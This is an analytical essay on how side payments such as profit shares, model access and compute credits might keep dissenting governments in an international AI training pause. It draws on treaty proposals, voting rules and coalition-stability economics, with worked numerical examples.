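# Paying Dissenting Governments to Keep an International AI Pause Together

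## What a pause would cost a member of a joint AI project

An international AI pause is a proposed agreement under which governments would stop the training of more capable AI models until they judge it safe to continue. Some proposals put the pause inside a joint project, in which several governments fund and oversee the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The members would develop AI together until they neared a dangerous threshold, and then all stop. Presumably some member governments, called dissenters here, would oppose starting or continuing the pause. One way to secure a dissenter's agreement is a side payment, which is anything of value that a party receives for accepting an agreement it would otherwise reject, such as money, a share of profits, or a right to use later models or computing time.

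Nobody knows whether such payments would secure lasting cooperation or encourage governments to object in order to be paid. No joint project of this kind exists, so nobody has yet seen a government accept money to keep to an AI pause. The evidence consists of written proposals, bargaining theory and past cases in which states accepted payment to stop an activity, keep an agreement or drop a veto.

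*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes a joint project with at least a short monopoly on building artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The monopoly is meant to let the project stop for a few months at a time without a close competitor overtaking it. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project. This would make a pause considerably harder on them, because a country that has closed its own programme in favour of a common one has nothing to fall back on when the common one stops.

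### What stops and what keeps running

A pause is an agreed halt to training more capable models, so the project's members give up its next model. Models already approved may stay in use. A ministry or hospital that relies on one can keep using it, and the project can keep charging for it.

Proposals differ widely on what a pause would restrict and how long it would last. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose prohibiting training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic steps of arithmetic. They would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and leave smaller runs alone. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above their ceiling. They would also outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence,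 and they accept that the halt might last for decades. Forethought's draft treaty requires permission only above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling in the first proposal, and its pauses would last months. A payment that compensates a member for the milder pause might cover only a tiny fraction of the cost of the stricter one.

A ceiling on computation would not stop all progress either. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving the models developers train under it. This reduces the loss for every member, but it also gives a suspicious member another reason to worry.

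### Why a government might object, and whether money would help

Lost income is the easiest objection to answer. Suppose a member holds a 5 per cent benefit share, which is a fixed claim on the project's income or output, and the project expects to earn 200 billion dollars a year with its next model or 120 billion with the models already in use. A one-year pause then costs the member 5 per cent of the difference, or 4 billion dollars. Compensation should be based on that loss rather than on the member's full 10 billion share of the expected income, because the member still receives the other 6 billion during the pause. Environmental treaties use a similar measure called incremental cost, which is what a party spends to comply beyond what it would have spent otherwise. The member's loss is hard to measure because nobody can observe the income from a model that was never trained, and the member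 who supplies the forecast has a reason to inflate it.

A member's losses could also extend well beyond the project's own accounts. Finke assumes that governments negotiating a limit on AI would expect unrestricted development to bring a substantial and sustained rise in economic growth. If a 2 trillion dollar economy grows by one percentage point less for one year, it produces 20 billion dollars less that year, and output stays lower afterwards unless growth later makes up the gap. Countries that sell chips or chip-making machines might also lose orders. Payments could in principle cover all these losses, but it is less clear whether other members would pay that much.

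A government that is behind in AI has a different complaint, which is that a pause would keep it behind. China's president, Xi Jinping, expressed the general worry in July 2026, though he was speaking of access to AI and not of a pause. He warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Cash is a poor answer to this complaint, because the pause forbids what a latecomer would buy with it. Two better answers are guaranteed access, a promise that a government may use specified present or future models on stated terms, and a compute credit, a claim on a stated amount of computing time, usually for permitted uses only. Both would let the latecomer use advanced AI but not build it, and building it is the whole aim for some governments.

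The leading country, by contrast, fears losing its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate the American lead over China at around six months, and Finke estimates it at around seven. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as writing in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. A pause of that length that bound only the United States would use up the lead. Scher and colleagues say that even the agreement they propose, which also binds China, would cede it.

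Money does little to offset a loss of relative power, because it makes the receiver richer but leaves the rival's models as good as they were. Members can do more through power-sharing, which means transferring something, such as control rights, that changes the balance of power between giver and receiver. But one member gains influence only if another gives it up, so the project cannot compensate every member this way at once. If the feared rival is outside the project, as China may well be, no transfer among the members addresses the loss of relative power.

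Some governments may simply think the danger is smaller than their partners do. This may be one of the easier disagreements to settle with money, because neither side has to persuade the other. Suppose one member believes that a year's pause spares it an expected loss of 10 billion dollars at a cost of 3 billion, while a second believes the pause spares it only 1 billion at the same cost. By their own estimates, the first gains 7 billion and the second loses 2 billion, so any payment between 2 and 7 billion from the first to the second leaves both better off. The bargain's weakness is that the second member still does not believe in the pause. Finke expects governments to revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than in other policy fields, and the second member will want a larger payment each time it comes to expect more from the next model.

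A payment cannot resolve a member's doubt that its rivals have stopped, because it gives the member no information about what they are doing in data centres abroad. Scher and colleagues put verification at the centre of their draft because the parties distrust each other. Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, monitor what the chips do, and rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect forbidden research. The members could spend money on inspectors instead of paying the doubting government. Paying that government may even add to the distrust, because the other members must then ask whether it is complying itself. But Scher and colleagues admit that inspection risks leaking sensitive information, so a member could want proof of its rivals' conduct and refuse to supply proof of its own.

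### Voting against, leaving and cheating

A dissenter can act on its objection in three ways, and a payment that prevents one of them need not prevent the others.

A dissenting member can vote against the pause and then comply. How much its vote matters depends on the voting rule. In Forethought's design, the United States holds 52 per cent of the votes and most decisions need a simple majority, so on an ordinary question no other member could block a decision the United States supported. A project has reason to worry mainly about a member whose exit or veto would end the pause. Paying the other members for their votes would achieve little beyond the appearance of unanimity.

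A dissenter can also leave, and its outside option is what it would get by leaving, after any penalty. Forethought proposes cutting off AI-related trade with countries that train frontier models without permission. That would leave a small economy with a poor outside option, though a large economy with its own chips and laboratories would probably have a tolerable one. Finke recommends that a member give four months' notice, because companies have built a frontier data centre in about that time and the remaining parties need to be able to respond to a newcomer. Four months is rather short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements.

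A dissenting government could also stay in the project, collect its payments and train AI models in secret. Finke argues that members are more likely to violate an agreement when it leaves them too little sovereignty, including a plausible way out. If he is right, making exit easier would reduce the temptation to cheat, but it would also make a threat to leave more believable, so the dissenter could demand larger payments. Payments would also have to depend on conduct that other members can check, because a project that pays for membership alone would pay members who cheat.

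A government that objects to the cost of a pause may be a strategic holdout, meaning that it would gain from agreement anyway but withholds or delays consent in order to be paid, or paid more. It will make the same arguments as a sincere dissenter about lost growth, national security and exaggerated risks, and some of what it says will be true. Its earlier conduct offers some evidence of its motives, such as whether it had budgeted for larger training runs before anyone mentioned compensation. This evidence is not conclusive, because a government that expects compensation can start a programme in order to be paid to close it.

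### Where things stood in December 2026

As of 4 December, the nearest thing to a joint project was the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory that France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched in Paris on 2 December. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* put its first-phase resources at more than one billion euros and reported that the seven states were considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, equal to about 11,400 processors running continuously. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory will work on frontier models and should open in the second quarter of 2027. It has not yet trained anything that its members could agree to pause.

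Companies, not governments, have made the pauses so far. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly. Other major developers backed him, but White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported that policymakers remained divided. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Smaller internal research continued. Amodei considers a full stop or pause hard to achieve and undesirable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Sceptics had some grounds for doubting even the slowdown, because earlier in November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid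 slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before.

Hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), but the proposal did not stop any training.

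The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission went further than other governments when they called on 22 September for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, as *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported. The American president, Donald Trump, has refused such measures. At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called the technology "almost completely good" and rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026). In September he had declined to add guardrails because he wanted to protect American leadership. He thus thinks the danger is low and fears losing the lead, and money would address only the first of these.

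The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected it to cover methods for testing models before release and human control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and the two governments also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. In Shenzhen, the two presidents added that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. None of this would let either government check whether the other had stopped a training run. In the same week, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said that American laboratories had to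 keep their lead, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. The presidents planned to meet again in mid-December.

No government has yet joined an AI pause, so the case for paying dissenters has to be tested against older agreements. Governments have accepted payment to stop hunting seals at sea, to stop making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and to give up nuclear weapons. A signature proves little, because a dissenting government can sign, take the money and return a year later with a new objection. These agreements should be judged by whether the government stopped after it was paid, did not start again, and did not ask for more.

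## What the project could offer: profit shares, model access and computing time

Most proposals for a joint project don't specify who would receive what. Forethought tried to be concrete, though this meant probably getting the details wrong, and its draft treaty contains enough numbers to work out what a government would gain. Forethought has no plans to take the work further.

Nine governments would found the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea) would hold 15 per cent between them. Companies and other governments could buy 23 per cent in stages, as the project needed money for successive training runs. The last 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that have not attacked a member or trained a model above the treaty's threshold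 without permission. They would share half of this equally and half in proportion to population.

Suppose all 193 member states of the United Nations are in good standing, and India has 1.46 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people. Suppose also that the project earns 200 billion dollars a year, or 120 billion during a pause, as in the earlier example. If it paid out all its earnings, which is a generous assumption, the reserved equity would bring in the following sums.

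| | State with 1 million people | India |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the project's equity | 0.027% | 0.92% |
| Yearly payment with the next model | $53 million | $1.8 billion |
| Yearly payment during a pause | $32 million | $1.1 billion |
| Payment per person during a pause | $32 | $0.75 |

The small state does well because half of the reserved equity is allocated without regard to population. India does badly. If a pause cut its growth by one percentage point for a year, its economy of about 4 trillion dollars would produce 40 billion dollars less, about 36 times what its share pays. The reserved equity could reward countries that were never going to build frontier models, but it could hardly pay enough to persuade a country that might build them not to. Each recipient would also gain a little whenever another lost its good standing. If China did, for example, India's share would rise to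 about 1.1 per cent.

### Who could block a pause

Voting power depends on equity. Forethought lists the major decisions that need two thirds of the votes instead of a simple majority, including when to deploy a model, how to enforce the agreement and whether to amend the treaty. A pause in training is not on the list, so it would be an ordinary decision, and the United States alone could start, refuse or end one.

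Members could also build a pause into the project's policy on scaling up its models safely. The project must follow this policy, and adopting it takes a supermajority. The policy could require training to stop once a model shows certain abilities. The pause would then begin without a new vote, and dissenters who wanted to end it by changing that condition would presumably need two thirds of the votes, which would help the pause last.

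However, the United States and the other eight founders together hold 67 per cent, only a third of a percentage point more than they need for major decisions. If one founder with an average holding of just under 2 per cent defected, the rest would need votes from governments that had bought in later. Companies can buy equity but cannot vote with it, and the treaty text leaves open whether their shares still count towards the total. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project ignored their shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, enough to take even major decisions alone.

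Forethought's summary of the design adds a safeguard missing from the treaty text, requiring two thirds of the founding members to also agree to a major decision. Any four of the nine could then block one. New Zealand, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia could together block a major decision just as the United States could, with a small fraction of its equity. Whether the project has to satisfy one government or several may therefore depend on whether this clause is included.

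The leaders of every founding member would also have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, mainly to guard against the United States seizing the centres. Any one founder could use a switch to stop a training run that the majority had approved, but not to prevent a pause. This would be a crude veto, because switching off a data centre would presumably also stop the approved models there and cut off the income and access that other members had accepted as payment.

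Under these rules, the government most worth paying is that of the United States. Its partners could offer researchers, priority access to advanced chips and a share of the cost of training runs. Forethought expected the largest run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. The partners could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines or close their markets to American AI. Most of these offers are useful for training models, so they are worth less during a pause. Chips reserved for when training resumes would keep more of their value, but they would also give the recipient a reason to resume training sooner.

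### Shares of profit

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible benefits into financial proceeds, access to finished AI systems, and the resources needed to build them, such as computing power and data. Financial proceeds are the simplest to deliver. The project declares a dividend, and each government can spend its share as it likes.

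A pause would hold down the project's income, but the first year could still bring a larger dividend because the project would no longer be paying for training. Over a longer pause the models would age, and customers would leave if developers outside the project kept improving their own. A profit share accepted as compensation would be worth least to a government in a long pause, when its other losses were greatest.

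Profit shares also give dissenters the wrong incentive. Shareholders earn more when the project releases a better model, so each share a dissenter receives increases its interest in resuming. A fixed sum for each month of verified pause would avoid this, but somebody would have to pay it while income was low. The project could build up a reserve beforehand. In the example above, it would need 80 billion dollars to replace the income lost in a one-year pause. If it saved a tenth of its 120 billion dollar income each year, that would take almost seven years, which is probably longer than it would have.

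Under Forethought's rules, the members could declare, by a two-thirds vote, that a country was no longer in good standing, which would cut off its reserved share. This sanction is slow and cannot recover money already spent. Cash carries little direct danger, because a government cannot train a model with money if nobody will sell it chips. But cash frees other funds, which a government could spend on a secret programme.

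### Access to models

Countries in good standing would also get cheap, restricted access to the project's models through an application programming interface (API). A ministry's software would send requests to a model on the project's machines and receive the answers, but the ministry would not hold a copy of the model.

Model access is a payment only if the government could not get it anyway. Dennis and colleagues note that people in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's Llama 3.1, so sharing models may be redundant where markets already spread AI. The project would have to offer a lower price or models that it withheld from the public.

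A provider can control model access finely. It can offer a narrow model, such as one for medicine, instead of a general one, or a model two generations old instead of its newest. It can also log requests, filter answers, slow the model down or limit how many copies run at once. These controls make the payment safer for the provider but less valuable to the recipient.

A pause changes the value of some of these terms. If a dissenter is promised models one generation behind the best, it stays one generation behind for as long as the pause lasts, because no new generation appears while training is halted. If it is instead promised access to every model a year after the model's first use, it catches up completely within the first year of the pause. A government that fears being kept behind should care more about this difference than about the price.

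A promise of models that do not exist yet is harder to value. Governments have bargained for similar promises about vaccines for future strains of influenza. A government promised future models gets nothing until the pause ends, does not know what the models will be able to do, and depends on the provider's goodwill then. Like a profit share, the promise gives that government a reason to want the pause to end early.

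The provider can withdraw API access within minutes, but it can't take back a model once the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, are on somebody else's computers. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that by mid-2025 had been trained with more computation than their proposed ceiling allows, and developers had openly released the weights of many of them. They accept that nobody could stop people from using these models, and propose only to prohibit further training of them above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling for new models.

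The provider risks a recipient misusing a capable model or helping someone steal it, while the recipient risks becoming dependent on the provider. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful governments could use shared benefits to press weaker ones into policies against their interests. A country that had rebuilt its tax office and hospitals around a foreign model would hesitate to vote against the model's owner, even if the owner never made a threat.

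### Computing time

A compute credit gives a government more freedom than API access, because the government can choose which approved models to run and keep its data away from their developers. The credit is also easier to misuse, since the chips that run models can usually train them too.

Figures from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) show that even a small credit of computing time could be dangerous. Sixteen H100s, AI chips made by Nvidia, cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. They would take a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the group's draft starts to require approval, and two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24. Reaching the ceiling therefore takes about 280,000 hours on one H100. A credit of a million H100-hours, which 114 chips would supply in a year, would be enough for three forbidden training runs.

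The risk depends heavily on how high the ceiling is. The 100 million processor hours a year that governments were considering for the European Future AI Initiative would amount to about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP on chips as fast as the H100. That is more than 350 times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose, but only about a third of Forethought's threshold. A credit of that size would need strict supervision under Scher and colleagues' draft, whereas under Forethought's its holder could use a full year's allowance on one training run without asking permission.

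In the MIRI draft, governments would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Inspectors could tell partly from the wiring whether a cluster was suited to training models or only to running them, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips. Slow cables would therefore let a credit holder run models while making large training runs impractical. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure electricity use and repeat some of the declared work to check that it matched the declaration. If these checks gave too little assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, so the recipient of a credit could lose its computing time even if it had obeyed every rule.

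A credit could also cover some training. Scher and colleagues would allow supervised exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, in some cases above the ceiling. This might appeal to a latecomer that wants to build something of its own, although American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval for any training run above 10^22 FLOP.

Who can withdraw computing power depends on where the chips are. A country that provides computing time on its own machines can end it by closing the account. Chips on the recipient's own soil are harder to take back, but the MIRI Technical Governance Team, to which Scher and colleagues belong, points out that chips wear out and go out of date. A government that wants to keep its computing power therefore has to keep receiving new ones. The MIRI draft presumes approval for sales of chips between parties, but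 it requires the United States and China to agree on every transfer of chip-making equipment, in case a country joins, builds a chip industry and then leaves.

Even a credit that only covers running models may be dangerous near the threshold at which a joint project would pause. If the approved models can do AI research, a government can use its computing time to have them look for better training methods, without training anything. Scher and colleagues think that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. They expect inspection to become harder, and perhaps impossible, the longer governments wait. A project that stopped only at the last safe moment could therefore safely give away less computing time.

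### Benefits and power

Benefit-sharing, unlike power-sharing, leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged. Dividends, supervised API access and computing hours on the giver's machines usually count as benefits, while model weights, offensive military technology and a veto over what the project develops would give the receiver power. The boundary is not sharp, since a very large payment that the giver cannot stop could, for example, buy the receiver an army or an industry.

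Forethought's design shares both benefits and power. The reserved equity shares benefits, but it would not even give India a seat on the project's board, since seats are for countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. The founders' kill switches share power. So does a proposal to encrypt the model weights and divide the pieces among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

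A leading country will prefer to share benefits because doing so lets it keep its lead. A share of the benefits may be enough for a government that had little chance of building frontier models, but probably not for one that has to close a serious programme of its own. If China stopped its most advanced work in return for access to American models, it would have to trust the United States not to use its growing advantage against China.

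Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish two promises a leading state could make. It could promise that no state will get too far ahead, for instance by accepting limits on computation or sharing its best models. Or it could keep its lead and promise only not to threaten other states' security, above all their nuclear deterrents. Leading states would much prefer the second promise, but Aarne and Petrie think it would be very hard to verify, because new technologies could threaten a deterrent in ways nobody foresaw when the treaty was signed. States that are behind may prefer to insist on limits or sharing early, while they still have economic and military leverage.

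A joint project that gave a dissenting government model weights or chip factories to secure a pause could leave one more government able to break it. Atoms for Peace, the American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s, may similarly have helped some countries towards nuclear weapons.

### Whether the leader would keep paying

Most of these payments continue over years, so the recipient has to believe that the leader will keep paying. Governments ordinarily make such promises believable by ratifying treaties, accepting penalties in advance and building a record of keeping their word. These methods work only if the leader has something to lose by breaking its promise. If advanced AI gave one country such a decisive advantage that it no longer needed its partners' trade or feared their weapons, it could stop paying without consequences. Its partners can foresee this,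 so they may refuse a bargain today that would benefit everyone if the leader could be trusted to keep it.

A pause makes the problem smaller while it lasts. If the project stops before any country has a decisive advantage, and verification works, the leader still needs its partners and has reason to pay them. Payments during the pause are therefore more credible than promises about what happens afterwards. But access to later models, the payment that best answers a latecomer's complaint, is one of those promises. Forethought's treaty adds further uncertainty because it is only an interim arrangement. Permanent terms would replace it within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first, so members would renegotiate their shares when the leader's bargaining position might be strongest.

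Recent American practice gives recipients some reason for caution. Scher and colleagues refer to a series of American export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment that covered dozens of countries even before Washington tightened those on China in November 2026. According to Dennis and colleagues, American officials have also promoted access to American AI abroad to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets. Washington used access in these cases to protect its lead or to win customers. None of these cases shows that it would keep supplying a government in return for a pause, and a government that depended on American chips would risk losing them the next time American policy changed.

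One remedy is escrow, in which a neutral third party holds something valuable and releases it when agreed conditions are met. The leader could deposit 10 billion dollars, which would go to its partners if it resumed training early. The leader couldn't take the money back, as long as it had no power over the third party. But the deposit would deter only a government that expected to gain less than 10 billion dollars by resuming, and a government that expected to dominate the world economy would expect to gain far more.

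Paying in instalments limits what either side can lose. If the project owed a dissenter 4 billion dollars for a year's pause, it could pay 1 billion each quarter after an inspection, so that neither side ever risked much more than one payment. A latecomer could also limit its risk by halting its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the money stopped. But being able to restart would also let it ask for more money each quarter. Instalments also work only while both sides value the next one, so they would fail if the leader decided that it no longer needed its partners, which is what worries the partners most.

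Splitting the model weights would make it harder for the leader to take the project's model for itself. Forethought proposes this only if it proves technically feasible. An obvious difficulty is that a model normally has to be decrypted somewhere to run. If that happens in an American data centre, the other founders must trust the protection around the machines there. The split also does not protect them against a new model, because the American company that built the first would still know how to build another.

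Distributed data centres are a stronger protection, because a government cannot easily seize machines in another country. Forethought would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in the other founding countries. An American government that broke the agreement would immediately lose the foreign half and, if the kill switches worked, its own half as well. But it would physically control the data centres on its soil and could try to disable the switches first, so the partners would need to be sure that they would notice any attempt.

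Better chips might solve part of the problem. Aarne and Petrie examine a proposed device that would sit beside an AI chip and prove, or restrict, what the chip does. A leader could then place a model on another state's machines. The recipient could use the model in private but not copy it, and the leader could not take it back. Chips could also be made to stop working unless other states regularly renewed their licence. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use this veto often. Its purpose would be to give states that are behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

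These devices do not yet exist in a form that rival governments would trust. Each side might suspect a hidden weakness in a chip the other had designed, so Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the machine if the processors disagree. In 2025, Scher and colleagues expected reliable controls of this kind to take another two to five years to develop, and installing them would take longer.

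The two sides' interests also conflict over most of the remedies. The project wants to be able to withdraw a payment if the recipient cheats, while the recipient wants to be sure of keeping the payment if it complies. The project can cut off an API but can't take back model weights, so it would prefer to provide the API and the recipient would prefer to have the weights. The conflict would be easier to manage if an independent inspectorate decided who had cheated, but the leading states would have to let it rule against them. The MIRI draft does not go that far, because the United States and China sit on its governing council, which acts only by consensus, and either could block a surprise inspection of its own facilities.

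### Payment, fear and sanctions

Supporters of conditional benefit-sharing think it can draw states that aren't already worried about AI into an agreement. Dennis and colleagues suggest making access depend on compliance with safety rules. In *Chips for Peace*, Cullen O'Keefe sketches a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate AI at home, keep dangerous capabilities from spreading and share benefits to make up for the burden. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review several such incentives, including joint research and a rule that certified states must restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. They cite earlier research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement mechanisms. Even so, they regard reducing risk as the main reason to sign and benefits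 as an addition.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Coalition* (2025) relies much more on fear. It compares a halt to the alliances that rivals have formed against a common enemy. Britain fought beside the Soviet Union against Germany, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States spent more than 40 per cent of its annual output on the war, and nobody had to compensate it for joining. If governments came to see superintelligence as a comparable threat, they would presumably accept the much smaller cost of a halt.

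This is a serious argument against building an agreement around payments, because a government that believes a project could kill its whole population does not need a dividend to oppose it. But the wartime allies could see the enemy's armies, and the MIRI team concedes that the danger from superintelligence is less clear and less obviously external. The team also observes that coalitions last only as long as the threat does, so a successful pause might weaken its own support, since governments would see no alarming new models while it lasted. A dissenting government is also often less afraid than its partners, and their fear gives it no reason to stay.

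The MIRI team would add inducements and penalties for such governments. Members could use supervised computing clusters for beneficial purposes, and wealthier members would help poorer ones with the cost of monitoring, which is a heavier burden for small economies. Countries outside would lose access to chips and face import bans on their AI services. Those that moved towards superintelligence could expect sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or destruction of their hardware. These penalties would probably persuade a country that depends on imported chips, but they would be much less credible against the United States or China, which would have to lead the enforcement.

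The MIRI team would also restrict what a member could take with it when it left. Over 12 months, a departing state would have to help put its large computing clusters out of use, and it would remain exposed to sanctions and attack if it then raced towards superintelligence. A dissenter that had accepted chips in return for pausing could not leave with them. But a government that already doubted the pause would know this before it joined, and might decide it was safer never to move its own chips into the monitored facilities.

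## When payment holds a coalition together and when it attracts holdouts

A dissenting government will stay in a pause only if the payment at least covers the difference between what it would get by leaving and what it would get by staying unpaid. The other members must also gain enough from the pause to pay every dissenter and still be no worse off than if the pause ended.

Economists who study climate treaties combine these two conditions in a test they call potential internal stability. They compare a coalition's total payoff, V, with the sum of its members' outside options, O, assuming that each member leaves alone. Weikard and Dellink (2008), in *Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations*, explain that payments can keep all n members in only if

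V ≥ O₁ + O₂ + … + Oₙ

If V is larger, the coalition can give each government the value of its outside option and divide what is left. If V is smaller, at least one member will do better by leaving, however the coalition divides the money. Passing the test shows that suitable payments exist, but the members still have to agree on them, and each has a reason to exaggerate what it needs.

### Five members and a one-year pause

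Suppose a joint project has five members, A to E. Compared with the pause ending, a year of pause is worth 30 billion dollars to A, 20 billion to B and 10 billion to C, while it costs D 8 billion and E 12 billion. Any exit ends the pause, so every member's outside option, meaning what it gets by leaving, is zero. The pause is worth 40 billion to the five together, which easily exceeds the sum of their outside options. A, B and C can therefore pay D 8 billion and E 12 billion to cover their losses and still have 40 billion left between them.

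This works if everyone is honest about what the pause is worth to them. If the supporters share the bill in proportion to their gains, an honest C pays 3.3 billion and keeps 6.7 billion of its 10 billion gain. But if C claims that the pause would cost it 8 billion, and the others believe it, C receives 8 billion and keeps its whole gain. A and B can still afford this. But B has the same incentive to lie, and if it also claims to lose 8 billion, A's bill exceeds its gain.

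| | Members who pay | Their total gain | Bill | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | A, B, C | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| C claims to lose 8 | A, B | 50 | 28 | 22 |
| B and C both claim to lose 8 | A | 30 | 36 | −6 |
| The same claims, with a penalty of 5 for leaving | A | 30 | 16 | 14 |

B and C would each like to be the only one lying. Either lie would succeed alone, but both together would end a pause that all three supporters want. Neither government can be sure what the other will claim. A could assume B is lying and refuse to pay it. A would be right about B, but making the same assumption about D would end the pause.

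A can't easily pay B and C to be honest either, because it would have to give them the 8 billion each that they could get by lying, which brings the total back to 36 billion. If A instead capped total payments at 20 billion and scaled down every claim to fit, D would receive 4.4 billion and E 6.7 billion. That is too little to keep either of them, so the sincere dissenters would leave while B and C, which lied, would stay. A better approach is to pay only for costs that somebody can check, as the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund tries to do for ozone-depleting chemicals.

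### Penalties

A penalty makes leaving less attractive, so a smaller payment can prevent it. If a member that leaves loses 5 billion, B, C and D will each stay for 3 billion and E for 7 billion. Even if two members lie, A's bill falls from 36 billion to 16 billion and the pause survives.

But the penalty does not stop the lying, and B and C could respond by inflating their claims. If each claimed to lose 16 billion instead of 8, the bill would rise to 32 and the pause would fail again. A penalty also moves some of the cost onto sincere dissenters. D loses 8 billion from the pause and receives 3, so it is 5 billion worse off than if nobody had paused. A government that foresees this may refuse to join the project unless membership is worth at least 5 billion to it in other ways.

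It is also unclear whether anyone could impose a large penalty on a powerful member. Finke pessimistically assumes that the great powers in an AI agreement could not shut down one another's computing facilities and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Even the risk to its reputation would hardly deter a leader that no longer needed its partners' trade.

### Pivotal members

E needs 12 billion to stay, but it can ask for much more. If it leaves, A, B and C lose 60 billion in gains. They have to give D 8 billion of that, so they would pay E up to 52 billion to keep the pause going. Any payment from 12 to 52 billion satisfies both conditions. The price depends on bargaining, for instance on who can wait longer and whose threats the others believe.

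D could make the same argument and demand up to 48 billion. If D and E each asked for its costs plus half of the 40 billion surplus, they would take 28 and 32 billion, which together equal the supporters' entire gain. Neither would have to lie about its costs to demand this much, because the others need both signatures.

A penalty of 5 billion lowers the least that E will accept to 7 billion, but it doesn't lower the most that E can demand, which depends on what E's partners would lose. If the partners do not receive the penalty themselves, E's maximum rises to 57 billion, because D will now accept 3 billion, which leaves more for E.

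Members could weaken E's bargaining position by agreeing to continue the pause without it. If E's exit would then cost the other four only 10 billion, they would let it leave rather than pay the 12 billion it needs to stay. In Forethought's design, only the United States could end an ordinary pause by itself, so only it could charge a pivotal member's price.

But a pause that survives an exit gives members another reason to leave, because they could train new models while their rivals paused. Suppose this head start would be worth 10 billion to any member that left alone. The five outside options would then add up to 50 billion, more than the 40 billion the pause is worth to the five together, and no set of payments could keep them all. A penalty of 5 billion on each member that left would reduce the sum to 25 billion and make payments workable again. Without penalties, the project has to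 choose between a pause that ends if anyone leaves, which lets every member demand payment for staying, and a pause that continues, which every member would like to leave while the others stay.

### What economists have found

Climate economists have studied payments between governments since the early 1990s. Some conclude that payments could bring nearly every country into an agreement, while others conclude that payments could drive away countries that would have joined without being paid.

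The climate models treat emissions cuts as a public good, which benefits every country whether or not it contributes. A pause is partly similar, since a country that keeps training still benefits when its rivals take fewer risks. But one country could wipe out that benefit by training a sufficiently dangerous model, while a country that pollutes more only weakens what the others achieve. The climate models may therefore understate how much damage one country could do by leaving a pause.

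Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, found that without payments only a fraction of the negotiating countries would form a stable coalition. Members could enlarge it by paying others out of their own gains, in some cases until every country had joined, but only if there was some form of commitment. The members that pay must somehow bind themselves to stay, because free riders gain more from a larger coalition, so each new member makes leaving more tempting.

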